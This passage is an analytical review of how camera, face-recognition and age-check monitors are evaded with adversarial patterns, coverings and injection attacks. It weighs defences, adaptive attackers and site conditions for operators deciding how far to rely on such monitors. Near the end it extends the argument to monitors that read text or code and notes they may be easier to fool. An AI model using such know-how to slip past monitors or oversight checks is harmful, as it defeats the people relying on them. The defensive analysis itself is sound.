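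We know these rates because the toll system registers a crossing even when it can't identify the vehicle. A roadside police plate reader doesn't collect tolls, so when it fails to read a plate, there is no unpaid bill for anyone to notice. Drivers try to evade these cameras too. *Fighting Flock* (Schappert, 2026) describes attempts against Flock's cameras that range from plate covers to AI-generated patterns like the one on the wrapped Toyota.

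### A cardboard box and tyres on a bomber

Soldiers have strong reasons to evade machines, and in the best-known example they did it without computers. Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) recounts a test by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Engineers spent six days training a robot to detect people as Marines walked around it. Eight Marines then tried to reach the robot undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up disguised as a fir tree.

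These tricks worked for different reasons. The somersaulting Marines were in full view, but the model failed to recognize them, probably because it was trained on people walking. The box hid the people inside it from the camera. A guard should still be suspicious of a box crossing open ground, so a rule that reacts only to human shapes was also at fault. An alert for any large moving object would have caught the box, but loose tarpaulins would also set it off in a windy yard. The story was published second-hand and concerns a robot with six days' training, so it is weak evidence of how often a finished product would miss a box.

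Covering military equipment is a more direct attack on the model. Russia has laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers, and in 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. The aircraft stays in view, so the tyres would fool the model with unfamiliar objects instead of a computed pattern. Moore was talking about computer vision in general, not reporting how often weapons missed their targets. Decoys are harder still to interpret, because a convincing dummy tank would also fool a person looking at the same picture. An attack on one therefore doesn't reveal a weakness specific to AI.

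### What the lack of recorded cases can show

None of these cases needed a computed pattern, and searches of public records have found hardly any attacks that used one. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022, and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Tuovinen and Halunen, in *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, searched six databases in November 2023 for confirmed cases in which someone deliberately exploited a weakness in an AI component and caused real harm. They found six cases, only one of which involved a camera. In that case, fraudsters hijacked the camera used for face recognition in a Chinese local government's tax system, without needing a printed pattern, and obtained $77 million through false invoices.

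Tuovinen and Halunen think the harm from computed patterns is probably still small, but they list three other reasons why a search might find so little: victims may keep quiet, reports may end up elsewhere, and the search terms may miss them. They assume all of these contributed. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* assembled a database of just 32 AI security incidents and notes that the accounts that do get published leave out crucial details about the company and its system.

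Cameras add another difficulty, because a successful evasion triggers no alert and the victim may never learn of it. A burglar leaves an empty shed and often a recording, and an investigator who watches it will probably notice a loud jacket, but someone who slips past a watch-list camera and catches a train leaves nothing to investigate. The absence of reports is therefore fairly good evidence about burglars but poor evidence about people avoiding a watch list. Failed attempts may not provide much evidence either, since a guard who catches someone in a strange shirt may not realise what the shirt was for.

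A short calculation shows how much depends on this. If each attempt has a chance *q* of leading to a public report that mentions the pattern, the chance that *N* attempts produce no report is (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>. By the usual 95% standard, the largest number of attempts still consistent with no reports is

$$N_{\max}=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}\approx\frac{3}{q}$$

If one attempt in ten would become public, the absence of public reports means there have been no more than about 28 attempts. If only one in a thousand would, there could have been up to about 3,000. Nobody has measured this fraction, *q*, for camera monitors.

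The past may also be a poor guide to the next few years, because patterned clothing has only recently become easy to buy. In September 2026, Ynetnews quoted Nick Tidball, co-founder of the clothing brand Vollebak, as saying that such clothing was popular in countercultural fashion and that one celebrity wearing it could make it widely popular. If that happened, many more people would walk past cameras wearing computed patterns, most of them with no criminal intent.

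How often attacks happen matters to an operator deciding whether to pay for protection. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), argue that most companies don't need a robust model, meaning one trained to resist attacks, because such models cost more and usually make more ordinary mistakes. In their simplified calculation, attacks always beat a normal model and never beat a robust one. If the normal model has accuracy *A*, a share *p* of inputs are attacks, and a successful attack costs *c* times as much as an ordinary mistake, the robust model is worth having as long as its loss of accuracy *z* satisfies

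$$z<\frac{c\,p\,A}{(1-p)+c\,p}$$

This leaves out the extra cost of training. In Raff and colleagues' example, the normal model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks and both kinds of error are equally harmful, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. They acknowledge that an attack may do far more harm than an ordinary mistake. If it does 100 times as much, the operator could accept a loss of about 48 percentage points in accuracy when 1% of inputs are attacks, but less than one point when one in 10,000 are. The acceptable loss for a camera monitor therefore depends on *p*, the share of inputs that are attacks, which can't be determined from incident records.

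## Defences and the adversary who adapts

An operator deciding whether to pay for a more robust monitor needs to know how much it would protect against different kinds of attacker. Many defences work well against patterns computed without knowledge of the defence, but far fewer work against an attacker who knows how the defence works and recomputes the pattern to beat it.

### Training on attacked images

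The most direct defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data along with the correct answers. In its full form, a program computes the patch that does the most harm to the current model, adjusts the model to give the right answer despite the patch, and then repeats both steps many times:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{p}\,J\big(f_\theta(A(x,p)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

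As in the attacker's formula, *A* places the pattern *p* in the picture *x*, and *J* measures how far the model *f* is from the correct answer *y*. *θ* is the model's internal weights. Training is slow because the defender's search for good weights contains the attacker's whole search for a good pattern. *IPG* (2025) points out that a patch can appear in so many places in a detector's pictures that computing a new one at every step is impractical. Training on a fixed collection of patches takes less computation, but the model may learn to resist only those patches.

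*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes adversarial training as one of the few defences that remain effective against informed attackers. But it notes that the method works less well for large models, gives little protection against other kinds of attack, and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

### Finding and masking a patch

Another approach is to clean the picture before it reaches the detector, without changing the detector itself. A separate program looks for areas that resemble a computed patch, for example because the colours change abruptly from pixel to pixel, and blacks them out, smooths them or paints over them. The detector can usually still recognise a person with a blank area on the chest.

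In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared nine defences of this general kind on 11 detectors. Without a defence, the patches cut average precision for people to 30.7. The three best defences raised it to about 76. One of them, PAD, took about 30 seconds per image, so one second of video at ten frames a second would take five minutes to process. Another, NutNet, took 71 milliseconds per image, just fast enough for one camera at that frame rate.

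The defences helped much less against patches designed to look like ordinary pictures. Against two such attacks, none of the six defences compared in detail raised average precision by more than about 13 points. These patches also did less damage in the first place, leaving average precision at 71 to 73, compared with 34 for the 2019 patch of Thys and colleagues. An evader can make a patch look natural to get it past the patch finder, but that patch will probably hide them less well from the detector.

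Zheng and colleagues also photographed 30 printed patches at distances of up to 9 metres. Defences that had done well on image files generally did well on these photographs too, except for PAD, which often mistook people for patches and masked them.

### A guarantee against any small patch

A certified defence comes with a proof that, for certain pictures, no patch up to a stated size can change the classifier's answer, whatever the patch's pattern or position. The best-known is *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), which works with any image classifier. It covers different parts of the picture in turn and compares the classifier's answers.

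In a simplified example, a picture of a stop sign is six pixels long, and an attacker can place a patch over any two neighbouring pixels. Five masks, hiding pixels 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 and 5–6, ensure that at least one hides the whole patch. In this example, the patch is on pixels 2–3 and makes the classifier label the sign "give way".

1. The defence tries each mask on its own. The mask over pixels 2–3 removes the patch, so the classifier answers "stop". With the other four masks, at least part of the patch still shows, and the classifier answers "give way".

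2. The answers disagree, so the defence tests the minority answer. It keeps the mask over pixels 2–3 and adds each of the five masks in turn. The patch is already gone, so the classifier answers "stop" every time, and the defence accepts that answer.

The attacker might instead try to make a wrong answer the minority one. If the mask over pixels 5–6 gave "speed limit", the defence would keep that mask and add the others. Adding the mask over pixels 2–3 would hide the patch and produce "stop", and the defence would reject "speed limit" because the answers disagreed. A wrong answer can't be unanimous in the first round either, because one mask always hides the patch. If the wrong answer has a majority, the right one is in the minority and passes the second round.

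This argument needs the classifier to be right about the unattacked picture under every pair of masks:

$$f(x\odot m_i\odot m_j)=y\qquad\text{for all }1\le i\le j\le k$$

Here *x* ⊙ *m<sub>i</sub>* is the picture with mask *i* applied, and *k* is the number of masks. Counting each mask paired with itself, there are *k*(*k* + 1)/2 combinations to check, or 15 in the example. Three masks of three pixels could also cover every possible patch and would need only six checks, but two of them could hide the entire picture. Using fewer masks reduces computation but makes each mask larger, which leaves less of the picture for the classifier to use.

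*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to road signs with 36 masks and 666 combinations. A single mask over the centre can hide the digits that distinguish a 30 sign from an 80, and the method could guarantee almost nothing with a normally trained classifier. Training the classifier on signs with pairs of masks over them helped greatly.

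The table compares these results with those on ImageNet photographs, where the patch covers 2% of the picture. On the signs it covers 2.4%.

| Defence | Pictures | Ordinary accuracy, undefended | Ordinary accuracy, defended | Guaranteed correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | ImageNet | 84.8% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| CertMask | ImageNet | 84.8% | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| PatchCleanser, normal training | Road signs | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% |
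| PatchCleanser, training on masked signs | Road signs | 99.2% | 93.7% | 60.0% |

The last row is a large improvement, but ordinary errors rise from 0.8% to 6.3%. In a test with actual patches, the defence lowered accuracy slightly with normal training, from 76.6% to 74.6%, but raised it to 85.7% with training on masked signs.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest ImageNet figure, using only one round of masks. Exactly six masks hide any given patch, and if the answers for the masked images disagree, the defence returns one that appears exactly six times. An attacker who could make a wrong answer appear exactly six times among the masked images where the patch still shows would create a tie. The paper proves that its masks cover every patch often enough, but that alone doesn't rule out such a tie, which PatchCleanser's second round would settle. The 62.1% figure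 therefore seems safer.

An operator can't use either percentage to judge whether a particular frame is safe. The check needs an unattacked picture and its correct answer, so developers run it on test sets to estimate how often the guarantee would hold. *MRCert* (2026) is an attempt to extend certification to pictures that may already contain a patch.

Strong certified defences also typically need 10 to 100 times as much computing as an undefended model, according to *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023). The paper's method runs the first part of the model once, on small areas of the picture, so that a patch affects only a few of the results. It then masks those results instead of the picture, so only the rest of the model has to run many times. The fastest versions are about as fast as an undefended model, but they guarantee the right answer for fewer pictures than PatchCleanser does.

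### Why a jacket is harder to certify against

These guarantees apply to classifiers, but most yard cameras use detectors. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) adapts the idea by running a detector on many masked copies of a picture and adding any objects that the detector missed in the original. Average precision on unattacked images fell by only about one point.

The guarantee depends heavily on where the patch is. When the patch covered 1% of the picture and was well away from the object, the method could guarantee detection of up to 61.9% of objects in one photo collection and 44.6% in another. When the patch was on the object, the figures fell to 21.5% and 18.1%, even though any box overlapping the object counted as a detection. The lower figures are the relevant ones because an evader wears the pattern.

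Clothing also breaks the assumption that there is a single small patch. *DisPatch* (2025) found that ObjectSeeker did significantly worse on pictures with several patches. A texture that repeats over a whole outfit is even harder to defend against, because any mask large enough to cover it would also hide most of the wearer.

### A second kind of sensor

Ordinary printed patterns should have little effect on thermal cameras, depth sensors or radar. Suppose a visible-light camera misses a person in a patterned jacket 70% of the time and a thermal camera misses them 10% of the time (invented numbers). If the misses are independent, a monitor that raises an alert when either camera detects someone will miss that person 7% of the time. It will also raise false alerts from both cameras.

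The misses are no longer independent if someone designs clothes to evade both cameras, as Zhu and colleagues did with their garment of printed cloth and metal film. Such a garment is more complicated to make or buy, so a second sensor still makes evasion harder.

### Checking for a live, uncovered face

A survey by Wang and colleagues describes how developers can apply adversarial training and certified defences to face recognition too. Many systems instead use a separate check that the face is live and undisguised. Some checks require the person to blink or turn their head, and others use depth sensors, near-infrared light or flashing lights. The simplest kind, known as passive software, examines an ordinary picture or video.

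*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports NIST's test of passive software from 45 developers. All 82 algorithms checked for impersonation, and 27 also checked for evasion. The test used about 20,000 attack attempts and 21,000 genuine ones. For each attack type, the table shows how many attacks the best algorithm missed in still pictures when it wrongly flagged 1% of genuine faces.

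| Type of attack | Missed, looking for evasion | Missed, looking for impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Protective face mask | 0% | No test |
| Photo or screen held up to the camera | 0.9% | 0% |
| The same, with its edges out of view | 6% | 0.5% |
| Silicone mask over the whole head | 5% | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 14% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 13% | 7% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 62% | 13% |

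For three more undisclosed types, which NIST used only in the evasion test, the best algorithm for each missed between 0% and 12% of attacks. No single algorithm achieved all of these results. Combining the scores of four good algorithms worked better than the best single algorithm on most types of evasion.

Evasion was generally harder to detect than impersonation, even with the same attack. NIST named only the attacks that several developers detected well, so we don't know what type 4 was or whether any type resembled computed glasses or makeup. The perfect score on protective masks applies to the cheapest evasion method, but wearing a mask is not by itself a reason to stop someone.

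The faces were also easier to examine than those on a street camera, because each picture showed one cooperative person near the centre with a neutral expression. The biometrics researcher Schuckers describes a newer dataset, MORSE-Face, that could provide a better test for surveillance. It has real, fake and covered faces at distances from 1 to 100 metres, indoors and outdoors. NIST does not appear to have published a newer edition of its 2023 evaluation, although in January 2026 it updated the results of *FATE MORPH*, a related test of software that detects pictures blending two people's faces.

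### Sending odd cases to a person

A live-face check or a patch finder can send a suspicious picture to a guard, who will easily recognise a loud jacket or a rubber mask and can decide what to do. This partly solves the problem described earlier, that a successful evasion gives the guard nothing to look at.

It is also easier to certify that a defence will raise an alert than that it will recover the right answer. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) presents HiCert, which certified 72.7% of ImageNet pictures against a patch covering 2% of the image with one model, compared with 64.9% for three earlier methods. HiCert can be adjusted to certify more pictures, but it then raises more false alerts.

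The guard's time limits how sensitive an operator can make the monitor. At a gate with 10,000 visitors a day, a 1% false alarm rate produces about 100 needless checks, which take 50 minutes at 30 seconds each. In the NIST test, the best algorithm had to flag 19.1% of genuine faces to miss only 1% of type 4 disguises. At the same gate, that would mean about 1,900 needless checks and 16 hours of work a day. If real evaders are rare, the guard may also get used to dismissing alerts.

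Xiang and colleagues note that an attacker can make a defence that only raises alerts raise them constantly. A driverless car would have nobody to respond to them. A guard could deal with one person in a strange jacket, but a group of people in similar jackets might keep the guard busy while somebody else walks in.

The best tool for alerting a guard may differ from the best tool for restoring a detection. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, NAPGuard was by far the best at locating patches, but NutNet was slightly better at restoring detections. NAPGuard was much worse at locating natural-looking patches, which a guard would also be less likely to notice.

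### When the attacker knows the defence

In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and recomputes the pattern to defeat it, just as earlier attackers accounted for printing or creases in cloth. A test with old patterns can't show how well the defence would work against such an attacker.

The record of such tests is poor for defenders. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* recounts three rounds of them. In the first, attackers evaded all ten methods for detecting altered images. In the second, they circumvented seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018. In the third, they broke all thirteen defences tested, which dated from 2018 to 2020. Most of this work concerned changes to image files, but patch defences have had similar trouble:

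| Defence | Measure | Attacker ignores the defence | Attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing abrupt colour changes (2019) | Classifier accuracy | 78% | 14% |
| Masking areas with unusual influence on the answer (2018) | Classifier accuracy | 56% | 13% |
| Adversarial training of an infrared vision-language model (2026) | Attack success | 15.33% | 78.00% |

The first two rows come from *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020), which allowed patches only in the corners of the picture. The third comes from *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026). The retrained model resisted the patch used in its training but failed against a new one computed by the same general method.

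Testing a defence with old patches can make it look stronger than it is. Chiang's team broke the smoothing defence, known as LGS, on classifiers. Five years later, LGS raised average precision for people from 30.7 to 71.6 in the main comparison by Zheng and colleagues, which used patches computed without regard to defences.

Zheng and colleagues ran adaptive attacks separately and found that they could substantially bypass existing defences. PAD remained fairly robust, while a faster defence called SAC was easy to bypass. They attribute PAD's robustness to its large, complex model, which makes it hard to work out how to improve the patch. That is a weak reason for confidence, because the seven defences that failed in the 2018 round had also relied on making this calculation difficult. The defences Jedi and Zmask held up for a better reason. They look for properties that patches seem to need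 to work, so an attacker who suppresses those properties also weakens the patch.

Clothing is a hard test because it can cover more of the body than a defence is designed to handle. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that one set of clothes defeated several defences in the physical world. It also reports tests of a defence called FNC on image files with adaptive patches of different sizes. When the patch was one and a half times its usual width, the defended detector did no better than an undefended one.

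Some newer defences look better. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) combines adversarial training with a method that separates coarse from fine detail, and includes adaptive attacks in its tests. Average precision stayed at 89.62% or higher against a range of natural-looking patches, but these were ready-made rather than recomputed against the defence.

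The same paper describes an attacker who doesn't know the defence as weaker but more realistic. That is reasonable for a police camera that outsiders can't buy. An adaptive test is the better guide for a product on open sale, because attackers can buy the product and study its defences.

### Who moves last

A laboratory test ends after the attacker's final move, but an operator can respond with an update, and the evader can then compute a new pattern. The advantage depends on how often the model changes and how long a new pattern takes to reach the people who wear it. If the operator updates the model every *T* days, each update defeats the current pattern, and a replacement takes *r* days to compute, print and deliver, the share of days on which evaders have a working pattern is

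$$\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{r}{T}\right)$$

The table applies this to a camera that keeps the same model for five years and one that gets a new model every 30 days. The delivery times are invented.

| Time to replace the pattern | Model fixed for five years | Model updated monthly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 99% of days | 67% of days |
| 45 days | 98% of days | 0% of days |

Against a fixed camera, the evader effectively moves last. Even a slow and clumsy attacker can buy the same model, spend months finding a pattern that beats it, and rely on that pattern for years.

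Monthly updates help much more against someone who orders printed clothing that takes weeks to arrive than against someone with a printer and a copy of the new software. The figures are also based on the optimistic assumption that every update defeats the old pattern, when a small update may leave the same weakness in place. Zheng and colleagues retrained three patch-finding defences on a larger collection of patches and tested them on the pattern from Wu's invisibility cloak, which was not in the collection. Average precision rose from 4.2 to 71.3 with SAC and from 52.2 to 73.2 with NAPGuard, but only from 18.3 to 22.4 with Ad-YOLO. An operator would have to test each update to know whether it defeats the old pattern.

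Evaders rarely learn whether they fooled the camera. Someone who walks past a police camera and isn't stopped can't tell whether the camera missed them, the guard ignored the alert, or the police decided to wait.

The operator can also keep the recordings and search them again with newer models. The evader can't change a jacket in last month's video, so its pattern has to beat every model the operator runs before deleting the footage. If the operator keeps footage for a year and each month's new model has a 10% chance of finding someone the earlier ones missed, that person has about a 28% chance of staying hidden (again with invented numbers). The chance of staying hidden is higher if successive models share the same weaknesses. This also works for the fixed camera, because the newer model can run on another computer.

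The operator must keep all the video, not only the frames in which the model detected something. This costs more and means storing footage of many people who have done nothing wrong.

Searching the recorded video again later also works better against patterns than against coverings. A patterned jacket leaves the wearer's outline in the video, where a better model may find it, but a mask keeps the covered part of the face out of the recording. A match made a month later can help an investigator trace someone on a watch list, but it comes too late to stop a burglary or keep a door locked. Each new search also produces false alerts that somebody has to check.

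## What the evidence implies for relying on a monitor

Updates and stored footage help an operator catch up with evaders, but they don't settle whether it is safe to rely on a monitor to guard a shop, a gate or a fence. Two short arguments start from facts and reach opposite conclusions, but neither conclusion follows from those facts.

### Two arguments with opposite conclusions

The argument against relying on monitors has three premises: researchers have made objects that defeat camera models, an object that defeats a model in a laboratory will also defeat a product, and people who want to beat a monitor will use such objects. The conclusion is that nobody can rely on a monitor against people who are trying to beat it.

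Researchers have made such objects, and the tests with control garments show that the computed pattern matters. But most of these objects fail against products, at least in the one area where anyone has tested many combinations. In the commercial car tests, 28 of the 30 combinations never hid a sign. Even an attacker who has the model's internals may still fail against a complete system. Wang and colleagues tried three sign-hiding attacks on the kinds of model that the original papers had used to compute them, and the attacks worked in 47.5% to 87.1% of frames on average. The team then estimated that if the car remembered every sign it detected, the attacks would keep the sign hidden for a whole approach only 5.2% to 45.1% of the time. These estimates are probably somewhat low, because the calculation treats each stretch of road as independent.

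It is also doubtful that evaders will use computed patterns, since people who evade cameras today mostly seem to prefer simpler methods. But a monitor that a cardboard box can defeat is no more dependable than one that a patterned jacket can defeat, so the argument is stronger if its premise is only that evaders will use whatever works. Even then, the conclusion is too strong, because a monitor that misses a third of evaders still catches the rest. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a miss.

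The argument for relying on a monitor starts from the car tests, where published attacks rarely worked on products. It adds two premises: that evaders can't expect to do better than those attacks did on average, and that they have no easier way past the monitor.

In the car tests, attacks meant to hide a sign rarely worked, but in the later test of false signs, two commercial cars displayed them in 97% of runs. Only a few demonstrations have tested patterned clothing on products, too few to give a success rate.

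We also don't know why the cars resisted, so we can't say which other products would. One possible reason is the cars' memory for signs. To test for it, Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. The fourth no longer did after 20 seconds, yet it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign reader. The only sign reader that any attack defeated was in a car with a memory. Memory may well make hiding harder, but it doesn't explain which of these cars resisted.

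The claim that evaders have no easier way to avoid the monitor is false wherever a hood, a box or a plate cover works. The claim about averages is also false, and simple arithmetic shows how misleading it can be.

### The average and the best result

The four cars had five sign readers between them, because one car read both stop signs and speed limits. The researchers tried six attacks on each reader (three methods, each computed on two surrogate models). Both of the attacks that worked were against the same car's stop-sign reader. The overall rate of 6.67% therefore describes an attacker who picks both the target and the attack at random. An attacker who can rehearse or choose a target does much better:

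| What the attacker does | Success rate in the car tests |
|---|---|
| Picks the sign reader and the attack at random | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |
| Meets a sign reader at random, after rehearsing all six attacks on it | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Targets the vulnerable reader, but picks the attack at random | 2 of 6 (33.3%) |
| Targets the vulnerable reader, after rehearsing | 100% |

The 100% success rate comes from three runs of each of the two attacks. At the usual 95% confidence level, three successes out of three are consistent with a true rate as low as 37%, which is still more than five times the average.

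An attacker would have needed to test the attacks, not just read the research, to find out which ones worked. The attack with the highest transfer rate in its original paper, 89.8%, failed against every car, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, was one of the two that worked. An attacker who tried all six on the vulnerable car would have found two that worked every time.

An average miss rate can also be misleading for disguises, because one kind may work much more often than the others. Ngan and colleagues report results for ten kinds of evasion attempt in NIST's test of software that detects disguises. When the software wrongly flagged 1% of genuine faces, the best algorithm for each kind missed about 12% of attempts on average across the ten kinds, but 62% for one of them. An evader who finds out which kind that is has a 62% chance of getting past the check.

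### When trying again helps

If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each try has an independent 6.67% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 50% after ten tries and 87% after thirty. This calculation would be badly wrong for the car tests, where repeating a drive never changed the result. The table compares the calculation with what an attacker would have achieved against a randomly chosen sign reader.

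| Tries | Formula | Same attack every time | A new attack each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.67% | 6.67% | 6.67% |
| 3 | 19% | 6.67% | 16% |
| 6 | 34% | 6.67% | 20% |
| 30 | 87% | 6.67% | 20% (only six attacks to try) |

Repeating the same attack doesn't help, because a pattern that doesn't suit the model fails for the same reason each time. Switching attacks helps, but it fools at most 20% of the sign readers, because four of the five resisted every attack.

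More generally, suppose the success rate *P* varies from one target to another but stays the same for every try on a given target. Then the true chance of at least one success, averaged over targets, can't be higher than the formula's answer for the average rate:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-P)^k\big]\le 1-\big(1-\mathbb{E}[P]\big)^k$$

The formula therefore gives an upper limit for someone who keeps using the same pattern, but someone who improves the pattern after each failure can exceed it.

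The formula also fails when a failed try can end in arrest. If each failure leads to arrest with probability *a*, and the tries are otherwise independent, the chance of ever succeeding is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,a}$$

Consider an evader who has a 6.67% chance of success on each try and keeps trying until they succeed or are arrested. Their chance of eventually succeeding is 88% if one failure in a hundred leads to arrest, 42% if one in ten does, and only 6.67% if every failure does. So a guard who reliably responds to alerts can make a mediocre monitor much more effective.

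If a guard arrests everyone who fails, each evader gets only one try. But thirty evaders with unrelated methods get thirty tries between them, and the operator suffers a loss if any of them succeeds. If all thirty instead rely on the same model of jacket, most will probably succeed or fail together.

### When a second monitor helps

Shared causes of failure also limit the benefit of adding a monitor. Suppose each of two cameras misses an evader 20% of the time (an invented rate). If the misses are independent, both cameras miss the same person 4% of the time. If the cameras always miss the same people, the second one adds nothing and the rate stays at 20%. For cases in between, with the same miss rate *m* for both cameras and a correlation *ρ* between their misses, the rate is

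$$m^2+\rho\,m(1-m)$$

A correlation of 0.5 gives 12%, three times the figure for independent cameras.

Two cameras that run the same model will probably miss many of the same things. A second viewing angle helps against a pattern that works only from the front, but much less against one that covers the whole body. A different type of detector should help more, since nearly all the YOLO patches that Huang and colleagues tested did poorly against Faster R-CNN.

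The operator therefore needs to know how often the second monitor catches people the first one misses, which may be much less often than it catches people in general.

### What decides whether an operator can rely on a monitor

Conditions at the site matter more than any average success rate. An evader can replace the average attack with the best one only by rehearsing and seeing which attempts worked. Retries raise the chance of success, up to the limits above. Having to look normal rules out many methods, because people nearby don't share the model's weaknesses. If a single detection is enough to stop the evader, the method has to work at every moment. The harm that would follow a miss determines how many misses the operator can accept.

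| | Shop camera with a list of known thieves | Passport gate | Unattended fence | Online age check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the evader rehearse? | Yes, by visiting without stealing | Rarely at the gate itself | Perhaps, on the same product | Yes, at home |
| Can they see the outcome? | Only if staff react | Yes | Only if someone responds | Yes |
| Can they retry? | Usually | Not without meeting an officer | If they get away | Often |
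| Must they look normal to people? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Does one detection suffice? | Yes, if staff act on it | Yes, it brings an officer | Yes, if it triggers an alert | No, if they can simply retry |
| What follows a miss? | Stolen stock | Entry under a false identity | Hours without interruption | Access until the next check, if any |

In the shop, an evader may need no equipment. Busch (2024) uses the term "concealer" for someone trying to avoid a watch-list match, and lists turning away from the standard pose as one method. A person looking down at a phone does this without seeming odd. The shop can still use alerts to prompt its staff, since it loses only some stock when the system misses someone. But a day without alerts is poor evidence that no known thief came in.

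A passport gate can stay closed until the traveller faces the camera. Someone on a watch list who uses their own passport also has to match the passport photograph without matching the one on the watch list, and a disguise that prevents one match will often prevent the other. Using someone else's passport avoids this problem but requires impersonation, which is harder.

Ngan and colleagues say that gate operators, for example, may want to limit false alarms to 1% because attacks are rare. At that setting, the best algorithms missed between 0% and 13% of impersonation attempts, depending on the kind. Suppose one traveller in 100,000 uses the kind that is hardest to detect (an invented rate). Among a million travellers, the software would flag about 10,000 honest people and nine of the ten impostors. It would miss the tenth, who would still have to match the passport. An operator can reasonably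 rely on such a gate if officers have time to deal with the flags. Ngan and colleagues note that some countries' border posts rely on software alone to detect fakes, without special sensors.

An unattended fence is the worst place to rely on a camera alone. Nobody is there to notice a strange outfit, so a blanket or a box will work as well as a pattern designed to fool the camera, and nobody responds if the camera misses the intruder. The operator's one advantage is that the intruder has to stay undetected all the way across. A lock or a touch sensor on the fence doesn't have to recognise a person, so a disguise doesn't defeat it.

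Online age checks heavily favor people who try to evade them. According to the *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, users completed more than 69 million checks at 32 services in the second half of 2025, and 91% of these services offered to estimate age from a face. Some services didn't check that a live person was in front of the camera, and many never repeated the check, so a child who got through once could keep using the service.

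Even so, only 5% of children aged 13 to 17 said they had got round a strong age check in the past year, though 16% said they knew how. Ofcom warns that children may not admit to it and that the true scale can't be established from the evidence. Internet Matters' much higher figure of 32% is partly due to including children who typed a false date of birth, and British law doesn't count asking for a date of birth as an age check. Many children also don't need to get round a check, because almost half of the pornography sites that children visited didn't have one. Ofcom's evidence suggests that the checks deter many children, so a service can rely on a check to reduce the number who get in, but not to keep out a determined child.

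An evader who feeds a prepared video file into the age check in place of the live camera picture (an injection attack) also avoids most of the physical obstacles described earlier, such as ink, lighting, distance, viewing angle and folds in cloth. Attackers avoid them too when a monitor reads emails, documents or code. The model receives exactly what the attacker wrote, no bystander notices anything odd, and a program can make thousands of attempts. The attacker may still not know which model the monitor uses, and other checks may catch the attempt. But the low success rates of printed patterns are weak evidence that a monitor reading text or files would be equally hard to evade.

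### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance on testing against deliberate evasion mostly concerns faces and other biometrics. ISO/IEC (2023), a standard from two international standards bodies, sets out how to test and report on systems that detect disguises and fakes shown to a biometric sensor. It excludes the security of the overall system, so a product can do well in the test and still fail in use because nobody responds to its alerts. A separate proposal, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, covers injection attacks and leaves disguises to the existing standard. A buyer worried about both therefore needs two kinds of test.

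NIST kept the attack types secret during its test so that developers couldn't tune their software to them. That secrecy is a useful model because, as Ngan and colleagues point out, real attackers don't advertise their methods either. But the test used stored pictures of publicly known attacks, so it did not include an attacker who adapted to the software.

Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* (2025), which covers age checks on pornography sites, distinguishes accuracy in a test laboratory from robustness in actual use. Under the guidance, services should test in conditions such as poor lighting and guard against tricks that children can easily use and might reasonably be expected to try. It also recommends a safety margin for age estimates. If the software might judge a 17-year-old to be seven years older, the service could ask anyone it estimates to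 be under 25 for further proof.

A margin wide enough for one attempt may be too narrow if the user can keep trying. A 17-year-old with a 1% chance of passing on each try (an invented rate) would have a 9.6% chance of passing at least once in ten independent tries. The real figure would probably be lower, because each try uses the same face. Under the guidance, a service can test its own system or rely on its supplier's tests. The criteria don't specify a number of evasion attempts or a maximum success rate.

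Ofcom penalises checks that are too easy to evade. Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety* describes a £1 million fine for AVS, a company whose age check accepted an uploaded photograph. A more accurate age model would not have solved the problem, either here or in the case of the video game character described earlier.

None of these documents covers a detector that looks for people along a fence or in a shop aisle. A buyer could still ask for an on-site test in which testers try to get past the detector, see whether each attempt worked, and adjust their methods. The results should list each method separately, including plain coverings, and the buyer should judge the product by the method that worked best against it.
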